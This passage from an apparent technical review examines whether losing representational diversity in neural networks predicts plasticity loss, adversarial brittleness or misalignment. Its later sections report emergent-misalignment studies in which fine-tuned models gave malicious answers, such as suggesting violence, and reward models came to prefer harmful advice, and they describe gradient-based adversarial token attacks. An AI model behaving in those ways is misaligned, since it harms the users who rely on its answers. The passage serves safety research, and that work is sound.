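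Moalla and colleagues also explain how a collapse can accelerate by disabling PPO's safeguard against drastic changes. PPO ignores an example once the probability of its action has moved by more than a set proportion. This works only if training on one state has little effect on others. Suppose the layer has only one live unit, whose activation is 1 in one state and 2 in another, and the agent takes an action with probability 0.5 in both. If the limit is a 20% rise, training on the first state can raise the action's probability there to 0.6, but this also raises its probability in the second state to 0.69, far beyond the limit.

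This is good evidence that extremely low rank does harm, but weaker evidence about moderate losses. Moalla and colleagues found no significant relationship between rank and these excessive changes while the representation was still rich. In the Atari games, the problem seemed to start at single-digit ranks. Moalla and colleagues still recommend acting earlier, because representations deteriorate gradually before they collapse.

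One of their experiments shows why a moderate fall in rank can be misleading. When the actor and critic shared most of their layers, the highest ranks fell in two games with frequent rewards, but performance was less likely to collapse and scores sometimes rose. In Gravitar, where rewards are sparse, the same change made rank and performance collapse completely.

### Settings that break the link

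*An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) provides the main counter-evidence. It repeated the comparison between rank and performance over a much wider range of settings. With one algorithm, a small batch size and a few learning rates, agents with higher feature rank scored better. When the comparison included more models and settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed ranks performed as well as the best agents in the narrow comparison, and some with high ranks performed badly.

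The type of unit explained much of the difference. Across 256 configurations in two Atari games, rank and scores were strongly correlated in networks with ReLU units but not in those with tanh units, which respond smoothly and don't die in the same way. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67. In the ReLU networks, rank was strongly correlated with the number of dead units. Feature rank can't exceed the number of live units, so if 400 of a layer's 512 units are dead, the rank is at most 112.

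The learning rate also changes what a low rank means. Gulcehre and colleagues identified three phases in the training of offline DQNs with ReLU units. Rank first drops abruptly while the agent learns simple behaviour, then rises as it learns more complex behaviour, and sometimes collapses again as units die. An agent with a low rank at the end of training may still be in the first phase if its learning rate was very low, or already in the third if it was high. In the first case, it may only need more training.

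Performance can also collapse without a drop in rank. In one experiment, Gulcehre and colleagues copied a partly trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on the games the original continued to play. When the copy used Q-learning, its performance fell dramatically while its rank stayed flat. With two other learning methods, its performance fell even though its rank rose.

Raising rank did not reliably help either. An extra training objective that compares altered copies of the same image prevented rank collapse when it had a large weight, but the agents then played worse. With a moderate weight, it changed neither rank nor performance much. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that a high rank may stop the network from ignoring irrelevant details in the image.

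These results show that a correlation from one algorithm and a few learning rates can't justify using rank to compare agents in general. They are still consistent with the claim that a network with almost no working features will fail.

### Dormant units, weight size and curvature

Researchers still disagree about what causes plasticity loss, and feature rank is only one of several proposed explanations. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) calls the precise cause unclear. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) also notes that there is no consensus, then proposes its own explanation.

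Counting dormant units is the simplest measure. It takes little computation and often detects the same damage as rank, since dead units reduce rank directly. But units can be redundant without being dormant. If a layer's 512 units are all active but form 256 identical pairs, its rank is at most 256. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) found that dormancy mainly captures units with low activity. On the sequence of ImageNet tasks, effective rank did put the training methods the paper compared in order. The largest factor by which any layer's weights can stretch an input was a less consistent guide.

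The overall size of the weights seems to be a worse predictor. Dohare and colleagues saw weights grow as plasticity fell, but *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) found that the ordinary network's weights grew on three benchmarks where it lost plasticity and also on two where it did not, so a warning based on weight size alone would have been wrong on those two.

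Moalla and colleagues found something similar for the size of the inputs to the last hidden layer's units, which grew steadily in every game and robot task. They associate this growth with the eventual decline in rank, so it could be an earlier signal than rank. But it would also give false alarms, because performance collapsed in only some of those tasks.

Curvature is a more promising alternative because it concerns how easily gradient descent can change the network. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in each direction. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity* attributes plasticity loss to a loss of curvature in most directions. *FIRE* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes it to increasing sharpness instead. Both can happen at once if the loss becomes sharply curved in a few directions and nearly flat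 in the rest.

A network in that state learns slowly. Gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. If the largest curvature is 1,000, the learning rate must be below 0.002. Along a direction with a curvature of 0.01, reducing the error to about a third of its starting value would then take around 50,000 steps. A network with a fixed training budget might learn almost nothing that depends on that direction.

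Feature rank and curvature are closely related in the last layer. For a linear readout trained with squared error, the Hessian is proportional to the uncentred covariance matrix of the features, so the loss becomes flatter in directions where the features stop varying. Feature rank therefore partly measures curvature without requiring labels from the new task, but it misses changes in earlier layers.

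Several of these signals may also share a common cause. *FIRE* proves that reducing DfI, a quantity computed from the weights, leads to smoother curvature, fewer dormant units and higher effective rank. Rank could therefore correlate with plasticity even if it had no separate effect on it.

| Signal | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Feature rank | Directions in use in the last hidden layer | Can stay flat or rise while performance collapses |
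| Dormant units | Units that are rarely or never active | Misses active units that duplicate one another |
| Weight size | Overall scale of the weights | Also grows in networks that keep their plasticity |
| Curvature | How the loss responds to changes in the weights | Requires data and labels from the new task |

Gulcehre and colleagues came closest to directly comparing feature rank with the number of dead units. They used each measure to choose an offline DQN's learning rate, then measured regret, for which lower is better. After 2 million training steps, regret was 0.24 using rank and 0.45 using dead units. After 20 million steps, when most ranks had collapsed, it was 0.40 using rank and 0.25 using dead units. The standard errors were about 0.1, so neither difference is conclusive, but rank may be more informative early in training and dead units later.

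### Rank as a sign of lost plasticity

Severe rank collapse is probably both a symptom of plasticity loss and a contributing cause. Moalla and colleagues convincingly explain how it disables PPO's safeguards, and an agent that can't tell states apart is unlikely to learn to treat them differently. Moderate falls in rank are more often a by-product of dead units, the learning rate or the type of network. Rank is also a poor early warning, because plasticity can decline without a fall in rank and the clearest harm appears only when few directions are left. It is still worth tracking alongside the number of dormant units, since it can reveal redundancy that counting them doesn't.

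It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Moalla and colleagues studied fairly small networks without normalisation layers or transformers, and the ImageNet classifiers learned thousands of tasks in a row. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur when there are few tasks. Liu and colleagues' study is more relevant. It found that effective rank tracked future learning over four fine-tuning stages, but the number of completed stages predicted future learning almost as well.

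### Why a flat spectrum can make a representation fragile

Losing diversity might instead make a model less brittle when its inputs change. A model that uses more directions can represent finer details, so a small change in the input may move its representation further.

The curve that represents the time of day, as cosines and sines of an angle θ with frequencies from 1 to K, shows how this works. If frequency k has amplitude aₖ, a small change in θ moves its two coordinates at a speed of k × aₖ. The squared speed of the whole representation is therefore

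a₁² + 4a₂² + 9a₃² + … + K²a_K².

With 50 equal amplitudes, a small change in the angle moves the representation about 29 times as far, relative to its length, as the same change would on a plain circle. If K grows without limit, the sum stays finite only if the amplitudes shrink fast enough at high frequencies. For a power law, the variance at frequency k has to fall faster than k⁻³.

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, proved a general version. If the inputs vary in d ways, the number of frequencies up to k grows roughly as kᵈ, so the n-th direction has a frequency of about n^(1/d). Its contribution to the squared speed is then n^(2/d) times its variance. For the total to stay finite, the spectral exponent must satisfy

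α > 1 + 2/d.

The limit is 3 when d is 1, 1.2 when d is 10, and close to 1 when d is very large. If the spectrum decays more slowly than this, the representation can't be both continuous and differentiable as the number of neurons goes to infinity. Two almost identical images could then have very different representations.

The same researchers recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at 2,800 photographs and found a spectrum with an exponent close to 1. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar exponent in macaques, although from only 166 neurons. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalysed the mouse recordings and estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 150, in line with the participation ratio. If the photographs had about that many dimensions, the limit on α would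 be 1.01, and the mouse brain would then use nearly as many directions as a smooth representation allows.

*The fractal brain*, a review, interprets this spectrum as a compromise between efficiency and robustness. On that view, either losing or gaining directions could make a system worse.

However, the theorem gives only a necessary condition. A representation with just two coordinates, cos 50θ and sin 50θ, has a participation ratio of 2, but a small change in θ moves it 50 times as far as on the plain circle. A model can therefore be low-dimensional and still very sensitive to small changes in its input. The theorem also assumes infinitely many neurons, so it doesn't determine how robust a finite network will be.

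### Testing the 1/n spectrum in neural networks

In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020), Nassar, Sokol and colleagues tested the idea by changing the spectra of artificial networks. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a penalty that pushed the eigenvalues, from the tenth onward, toward a 1/n decay. They then attacked the networks in two ways. One changed every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increased the loss. The other took 40 smaller steps and recomputed the direction each time.

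In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty significantly increased robustness to both attacks and greatly increased the number of directions needed to account for 90% of the variance. The ordinary network's spectrum was too steep, so in this case greater diversity went with greater robustness.

Completely flattening the spectrum of one layer, by contrast, made a network more fragile than an ordinary one. Nassar and colleagues whitened the second of the network's three hidden layers, giving every direction the same variance, which maximises effective rank and participation ratio. Giving the last hidden layer a 1/n spectrum did not fix this. Together, the two experiments suggest that robustness peaks somewhere between a steep spectrum and a flat one.

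The effect also depends on which layers are penalized. Without whitening, adding the penalty only to the last hidden layer made no difference to this three-layer network's robustness, while adding it to all the layers helped. In a convolutional network, penalizing the last layer alone was enough. Measuring only the last layer could therefore miss a fragile earlier layer.

Nassar and colleagues also compared their spectral penalty with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures sensitivity directly. The gradient penalty gave more robustness against adversarial attacks, although the resulting spectra did not follow 1/n. The spectral penalty did better against random noise in convolutional networks. A 1/n spectrum therefore isn't required for robustness, and it may help mainly by making the network less sensitive to its inputs.

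The experiments all used handwritten digits, with three random seeds per setting, and the main results show the best of three penalty strengths. They tested only one target exponent, 1, so they can't show that it is better than, say, 1.3. But they changed the spectrum deliberately, which makes them better evidence of cause and effect than correlations between finished models.

Gulcehre and colleagues give a less controlled example in which the lower-rank model was more robust. They compared offline DQNs with agents that had learned to imitate the recorded player, and the imitators had much higher feature ranks. During play, the researchers shifted or rescaled the images by varying amounts and measured the share of its normal score that each agent kept. Over six Atari games, the area under the curve of this share against the size of the change averaged 2.04 for DQN and 1.26 for the imitators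 with shifted images, and 1.60 and 0.87 with rescaled ones. The agents also differed in what they had learned to predict, so rank may not explain the gap.

### Perturbed text in language models

In language models, the intrinsic dimension of token representations can rise or fall when the input is corrupted. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways, including typing errors, random replacement tokens and shuffled word order. They used a version of TwoNN to estimate the dimension at each layer before and after the corruption, in four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models.

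At higher rates of corruption, replacing random tokens raised the estimated dimension in GPT-2, while typing errors and random characters lowered it in the early layers. All three made the text much harder to predict. At 30% corruption, the smallest GPT-2's average loss rose from 3.9 to 8.6 with random tokens, and to 7.2 with either typing errors or random characters. Neither a rise nor a fall in dimension was therefore a consistent sign of worse prediction.

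Chan and colleagues' most careful comparison was between adversarial and random edits. They chose the adversarial tokens with HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find the replacements that increase the loss most. For each edit, they also tried a random token in the same position, to separate the effect of the attack from that of editing the text. At a 30% edit rate, the smallest GPT-2's loss was 11.0 with adversarial tokens and 8.5 with random ones. The adversarial tokens also raised intrinsic dimension more.

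This fits the idea that fragility can come with more dimensions, but the experiment compared different inputs to the same model, so it doesn't show that a model with higher-dimensional representations is easier to attack. The rise in dimension may be a by-product of the attack, if unusual combinations of tokens spread the representations out by making the text more varied.

Comparing the model families also counts against using the change in dimension as a robustness score. Replacing tokens or words changed GPT-2's dimension more than Qwen2.5's, yet GPT-2's loss rose less from its starting level. With 30% of tokens replaced, it rose by 0.86 less on average. The families divide text into tokens differently, so their losses aren't strictly comparable, but the change in dimension clearly didn't determine how much the loss rose.

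The spectrum can cause brittleness to adversarial inputs, at least in small image networks, but the direction of the effect depends on the starting spectrum. Spreading variance more evenly helped a network with a steep spectrum but harmed a network whose spectrum it made flat. A fall in rank alone is therefore not an early warning of brittleness. Measuring how far small changes to the input move the output is more direct. For other changes in the data, Li and colleagues found that more pretraining made models more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data while effective rank was rising, but this is only a correlation between rank and sensitivity. A better test in language models would train copies of the same checkpoint to have different spectra but similar loss on ordinary text, then give them all the same unfamiliar and adversarial inputs.

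## Whether losing diversity predicts misalignment

Researchers have not shown that a fall in representational diversity predicts misalignment. The closest evidence is a comparison of participation ratios in one model, made after the model had become misaligned. Most relevant research concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

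### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley and colleagues' rates of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

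Other kinds of training besides insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with incorrect advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. But in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment across random seeds in only two. They argue that developers can often avoid it by stopping training earlier.

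*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict definition of emergent misalignment. Misbehaviour counts as emergent only if fine-tuning caused it, both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the training domain, and the model hasn't simply become less capable. The last condition matters for diversity measures because a model that has lost capability may also have lost representational directions.

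### A lower participation ratio in one misaligned model

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, by Costa and Vicente (2026), comes closest to testing whether losing diversity predicts misalignment. Language models can play many characters, and Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful fine-tuning damages the representations that keep these characters apart. The rival explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the characters intact and only shifts the model's default assistant character toward a more harmful one.

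They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-235B on insecure code and another on secure code. They gave both copies and the original model 1,000 prompts, each asking for a different persona, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. At each of the model's 94 layers, they centred the vectors for the last token of every prompt and computed the participation ratio.

At the final layer, the participation ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, and about 3.5% lower in the secure-code model, a gap of about 7 percentage points. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap was only 0.52 points.

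The direction of this result fits the hypothesis, but each condition was trained only once. Costa and Vicente's error bands come from resampling the personas, so they don't show how much the gap would vary between training runs. In Wang's healthy fine-tuning runs on a much smaller Qwen model, effective rank varied by about 1% between seeds. If participation ratios in the large model are about as stable, a gap of 7 points is probably real, but nobody has checked.

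The location of the gap also makes it hard to interpret. At the end of a prompt, the final layer's vector determines the first token of the reply. If the insecure-code model tended to begin its replies in similar ways, its participation ratio would fall at that layer even if the personas remained as distinct as before in earlier layers.

The participation ratio can fall without any direction being lost. If a cloud of points has equal variance in 100 directions, and the variance along one of them rises from 1 to about 4.6, the participation ratio falls by 10.5%, although the other 99 directions vary as much as before. Effective rank falls by only about 3%, so reporting it as well would have helped to spot such a case.

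The models' behaviour gives some reason to suspect that one difference between personas had grown. Costa and Vicente had four models, including Qwen3-235B, answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 of the personas. After training on insecure code, the personas' average answers differed from each other by 70% more, on average across the four models. Answers also moved toward the ends of the scale. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Exaggerating a single contrast between personas could produce both these changes and a lower participation ratio.

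Fine-tuning also made both copies of Qwen3-235B much less coherent. On a 100-point scale, the coherence of their answers to open-ended questions fell from 98.8 to 51.2 with insecure code and to 45.6 with secure code. Incoherence alone can't explain why the insecure-code copy lost more of its participation ratio, since the secure-code copy was less coherent. But the secure-code copy was a poor example of a healthy model, because it was so incoherent and its alignment score had also dropped from 93.1 to 82.1.

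In informal measurements on smaller open models, by contrast, participation ratio, effective rank and intrinsic dimension across personas rose in every fine-tuned model, including those that stayed aligned. Costa and Vicente also measured the participation ratio only after training, so their result couldn't show that a fall gives advance warning, even if it held up in other models.

### Compression without misalignment, and misalignment without compression

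The main safety argument for preserving diversity is that a model that loses it may also stop distinguishing harmful from harmless content. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports something like this in reward models, which developers use to score responses when training language models.

Researchers fine-tuned a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 pairs of responses, labelling harmful medical or financial advice as the better response. Before this training, the model never scored the harmful response higher in their test pairs. Afterwards, it did so in 86.0% to 97.3% of pairs from domains it had not trained on. The angle between its representations of harmful and sound responses also shrank, from 27.6° to about 3.5° at the token where the model computes its score.

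The control weakens this evidence for the argument. Puri and Prakash trained another copy to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. The angle shrank almost as much, to about 4°, but this copy preferred the harmful response in only 9.5% of test pairs. A readout can still separate two groups of vectors 4° apart if the vectors within each group vary even less.

They also trained the corresponding language model on the harmful pairs with DPO. The angle *grew* from 19° to between 51° and 56°, and the share of pairs in which the model assigned the harmful response a higher probability rose from about 25% to between 67% and 71%. Training changed the model's preferences but not its open behaviour, since none of its 800 free-form answers to other questions counted as misaligned.

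A reward model's score is the dot product of the last token's vector with a fixed direction. The model's preference reversed because harmful training rotated the vectors for harmful responses closer to that direction than those for sound responses. Politeness training didn't do this. These results measure the angle between two groups, not the number of directions, so they don't test effective rank. But they show that harmful and harmless content can become less distinct without misalignment, and that a model can come to favour harmful content while the two become more distinct.

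### The dimension of a change and the dimension of a representation

Many papers describe misalignment or safety training as "low-dimensional". They usually mean that the *change* in a model's representations lies along a few directions, which is weak evidence of how many directions the representations themselves use.

Suppose an input has the vector h before training and h + δ afterwards. The covariance matrix of the new vectors is

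Σ_new = Σ_h + Σ_δ + C + Cᵀ,

where Σ_h is the covariance of the old vectors, Σ_δ is the covariance of the changes, and C records how the two vary together. If δ is the same for every input, Σ_δ and C are both zero and the spectrum stays exactly as it was. The entire cloud has moved without changing shape.

Other changes can alter the spectrum a little or a great deal. The table starts from a cloud with equal variance in 1,000 directions.

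| Effect of training | Dimension of the change | Participation ratio of the representations |
|---|---|---|
| Moves every vector by the same amount in the same direction | 1 (0 after centring) | 1,000 → 1,000 |
| Removes all variation along one direction | 1 | 1,000 → 999 |
| Stretches one direction until it holds half the variance | 1 | 1,000 → 4 |
| Halves the length of every vector | 1,000 | 1,000 → 1,000 |

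A change confined to k directions can lower the exact rank by at most k, so a 17-dimensional change can eliminate at most 17 of a layer's thousands of directions. It can still greatly lower the participation ratio by making one direction dominant. Conversely, a change that affects every dimension may leave diversity unchanged.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, confuse the dimensionality of a model's representations with the dimensionality of the change that fine-tuning makes to them. They trained Gemma3-4B, a model that processes images and text, to give racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces. About ten components accounted for 60% to 70% of the variance in the fine-tuned model's activations, and they concluded that the harmful behaviour occupies a low-dimensional subspace. But they did not compute components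 from the difference between the fine-tuned and original models, and the original representations could have been equally concentrated, as language models' representations often are. The ten-component figure also held regardless of the size of the LoRA update, while misalignment scores rose with that size from 39 to 71 out of 100.

### Measuring what safety training changes

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) directly measures how activations change between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Nakamura ran 200 harmful requests through both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B and, for each request, subtracted one version's last-token vector from the other's. Nakamura then counted how many components account for 95% of the total squared length of these differences. This is the 95% count applied to uncentred vectors, though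 Nakamura calls it "effective rank".

Instruction-tuned models normally receive text inside a chat template, which marks whose turn it is, while base models receive plain text. Subtracting one from the other therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of formatting. When Nakamura put both versions' inputs in the same template, the number of components fell by a factor of 3.9 for Llama, 2.0 for Gemma and 2.2 for Qwen. The corrected counts, averaged over layers, were 12 for Llama (down from about 46), 17 for Gemma and 16 for Qwen.

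These counts are low mostly because of one shared shift. After centring, which removes that shift, they rose to between 76 and 80. If the average change accounts for 90% of the squared length, the other components need to supply only half of the remaining 10% to reach 95%, so the uncentred count can be low however varied the remainder is. The count also depends heavily on the layer, and was 5, 19 and 49 in three of Qwen's layers.

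Low counts also occur for differences unrelated to safety, so they are not a sign of safety training. Nakamura applied the same measurement to ordinary contrasts, such as English versus French and questions versus statements, and found that they took roughly 31 to 37 components in Llama and Gemma. That is only about two to three times as many as the safety-related change. Instruction tuning also changed the representations of harmless factual questions along only about 18 to 34 components, depending on the model.

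In Nakamura's experiment on a small network, the number of directions a change took up did not show how robust the change was. The network learned a simple classification task and a rule, standing in for a safety constraint, that overrode the task for certain inputs. Nakamura added a training term that spread the resulting change over more directions. At two strengths of this term, the change took up about 51 of the layer's 128 directions. After Nakamura disabled the same number of directions in both networks, the one trained with the weaker term still followed the rule every time, while the one trained with the stronger term followed it only 14% of the time.

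Nakamura's tests on the three language models suggest that safety behaviour can depend on a small number of directions, and that this number differs between model families. In Llama, the directions with the most variance were not always the most important for behaviour. A model could therefore lose a few directions that matter for safety while its effective rank and participation ratio stay almost unchanged.

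High dimensionality may even harm safety. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) reports that confining a model's representations to fewer dimensions can preserve its alignment and make its safety behaviour harder to undermine. This result contradicts the simple hypothesis that a model with fewer directions is less safe.

### Loss or shift

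Emergent misalignment appears to involve similar internal changes in different models. Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a "misalignment direction" from the average activations of each misaligned model. The directions from models trained on different harmful datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds behavioural evidence from three models trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The researchers paired misaligned answers written by the medical model with aligned answers. In at least 49 of 50 pairs, training on the financial or sports advice made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

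The direction associated with misalignment depends partly on the format of the training data, so there is probably no single axis of misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared these directions in copies of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on different data. The medical and financial directions had an average similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions averaged −0.04. Rewriting the same medical advice as code also lowered the similarity in a Qwen model.

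Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations to find interpretable features, then compared those features before and after harmful fine-tuning. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports features with similar effects in four open models.

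None of this shows a loss of diversity. The shared directions and persona features describe changes in average activation, and centring removes the average before anyone computes effective rank or the participation ratio. If harmful fine-tuning moved every representation by the same amount toward a toxic persona, the model could become badly misaligned without either measure changing. Costa and Vicente make this point about their own measurement, so they take a lower participation ratio as evidence of something beyond a uniform shift.

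Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B support the idea of a shift more directly. Nadaf kept the response identical and compared the model's activations when the prompt described the speaker as reckless or as careful. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the differences in four unrelated domains already lay along largely the same few directions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to use a contrast that the model already has.

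Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Removing directions prevented misalignment here, but it also stopped the model from learning the harmful task, so it may have worked partly by blocking the training altogether. Nadaf tested only one model.

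The best evidence for a loss of diversity, apart from Costa and Vicente's final-layer result, is Vetter and colleagues' finding that features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant activate more weakly after fine-tuning. These features may vary less between inputs, which could remove a useful distinction, or they may vary just as much around a lower average. Measuring their variance before and after fine-tuning would show which. Emergent misalignment looks mostly like a shift among existing directions, perhaps with some loss of variety in particular layers.

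### An experiment that could decide

A convincing test needs many harmful and harmless fine-tunes that differ as little as possible except in the content of the responses. The fine-tunes from Domingues and colleagues' benchmark would be a good starting point. They trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, which gives 104 harmful runs. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained harmless controls on the same prompts with the same settings. Their benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour on 3,202 test items, and it tracks capability and coherence so researchers can recognise a model that is merely damaged.

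An experiment would need several seeds per condition, because emergent misalignment often appears with one seed and not another. The harmless responses should also match the harmful ones in length and format. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that misaligned models seemed to recover very quickly with good data, but most of this effect disappeared once good and bad answers had similar lengths. Li, Dai and colleagues found that changing the format of training data without changing its content cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

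Identical settings don't guarantee changes of equal size, since harmful data may move a model further from where it started. One way to measure that distance is to run ordinary text through both models and average the divergence between their next-token predictions,

D = Σ p_base ln(p_base / p_tuned),

where the sum covers all possible next tokens. Researchers could then compare a harmful checkpoint with a harmless one at the same value of D, even if they come from different training steps.

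Researchers would measure effective rank and the participation ratio early in each run, before testing for misalignment, using the same protocol as for any other comparison of checkpoints. The probe corpus should include ordinary text, persona prompts, and both harmful and harmless requests, with separate results for each. Researchers should also choose the layers in advance, because with 94 to choose from, one is likely to show a gap by chance.

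The main test compares two predictors of how misaligned each run will become. The first uses the training loss, the distance D and the model's capability scores. The second also uses the change in rank, ln(rank now / rank of the base model). If the change in rank adds useful information, the second predictor should make smaller errors on held-out runs. These runs have to come from datasets and model families not used to fit the predictors. Otherwise, with only 13 harmful datasets, a predictor could do well by identifying which dataset a run used.

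Rank should also have to compete with more specific signals:

- The toxic persona feature distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones and sometimes gave a warning before behavioural tests did.
- *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) measures how far a fine-tuning update overlaps with weight directions that matter for alignment, and this overlap separated riskier datasets from safer ones.
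- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted alignment scores on individual questions from activations recorded before the harmful fine-tuning began.
- Li, Dai and colleagues found that prompts whose representations in the base model were closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They averaged the scores over groups of prompts and chose the best layer, so prediction for single prompts would be weaker.

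The last two signals predict which questions will get bad answers. To predict which runs will go wrong, researchers would have to average these signals over a set of questions.

A final step would test cause and effect by changing the rank directly. A penalty would keep the covariance spectrum close to the base model's in some harmful runs and make it steeper in some harmless ones. Both groups would need comparison runs with an equally strong penalty unrelated to rank. The harmful runs would still have to learn their narrow task, or the result would have the same weakness as Nadaf's. The penalty is only an experimental tool, since a model can raise its rank without becoming better.

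| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless runs lose the same amount of rank | Rank reflects fine-tuning in general and would give false alarms |
| Harmful runs lose more, but rank doesn't improve predictions on held-out runs | Loss, distance and capability already give the same warning |
| Rank improves predictions, but changing it doesn't affect misalignment | Rank is a useful warning sign, but preserving it would not make models safer |
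| Preserving rank reduces misalignment, and lowering it in harmless runs causes some | Losing diversity contributes to misalignment, and preserving it is a plausible safeguard |
| Misaligned runs gain rank | The hypothesis has the wrong sign, though a rise could still serve as a warning |

Even the fourth result would apply only to misalignment caused by supervised training on harmful examples, so researchers would have to repeat the test with models that became misaligned through reinforcement learning.

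## Ways to preserve diversity and what they cost

Effective rank and the participation ratio are smooth functions of a model's activations, so a developer can add a loss term that raises either one during training. Making the model more useful this way is harder. Researchers have the most experience with preserving diversity in self-supervised vision, where collapse does such obvious damage that most methods include some protection against it.

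### Variance and covariance penalties

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, prevent collapse with two penalties on a batch of embeddings, the vectors that come out of the projector. The variance penalty is

v = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the standard deviation of coordinate j across the batch. It reaches zero once every coordinate has a standard deviation of at least 1. The covariance penalty is

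c = (1/d) Σ Cᵢⱼ², summed over all i ≠ j,

where C is the covariance matrix. A third term pulls together the vectors of two altered copies of the same image.

The cigar-shaped cloud shows why the method needs both penalties. Each of its coordinates has variance 1, so v is zero even though 95% of the variance lies along one axis. The covariance of 0.9 gives c = 0.81. Whenever every coordinate has variance 1, the definitions imply that

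participation ratio = d / (1 + c),

which is 1.1 for the cigar. Lowering the covariance penalty therefore directly raises the participation ratio.

After 100 epochs on ImageNet, a linear probe reached 57.5% accuracy with the variance penalty alone and 68.6% with both the variance and covariance penalties. Without either penalty, the model collapsed. But more decorrelation doesn't always help. Bardes and colleagues also added the penalties to BYOL and SimSiam, two methods that avoid collapse by other means. The variance penalty raised BYOL's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and SimSiam's by 0.2, but adding the covariance penalty then lowered them by 0.7 and 0.5 points, respectively.

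Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, use a single matrix to match copies and decorrelate coordinates. Their Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between coordinate i of one copy's vector and coordinate j of the other copy's. The loss is

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Cᵢⱼ², with the last sum over all i ≠ j,

and λ is 0.005. Accuracy was 71.4% with the full loss, 57.3% with only the term that makes the copies agree, and 0.1% with only the decorrelation term. Random guessing among 1,000 classes also gives 0.1%. Decorrelation is useless by itself here because two vectors that have nothing to do with the image, or with each other, satisfy it perfectly.

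Both experiments isolate the effect of each loss term well, but they compare accuracy, not rank. The penalties don't require two copies of each input. *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning* (2023) drops the matching term and applies the other two in ordinary supervised training.

### Aiming for a round cloud

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, specify the entire shape of the cloud. They argue that embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same normal distribution along every axis, because developers don't know in advance which tasks a model will face. Part of the argument concerns linear readouts. When a researcher fits one by least squares, the total variance of the fitted weights is proportional to

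Σ 1/λᵢ,

which is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal. It is 2 for the round cloud and 10.5 for the cigar.

An ordinary least-squares readout still predicts equally well from either cloud. Its weights are most uncertain along the cigar's short axis, but the inputs also vary least there, and the two effects cancel in the predictions. When the readout has a penalty on large weights, as is common, uneven variance hurts tasks that depend on the short axis. Balestriero and LeCun prove that some such task always exists. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, reply that this is a worst case and that natural tasks can benefit from an uneven cloud.

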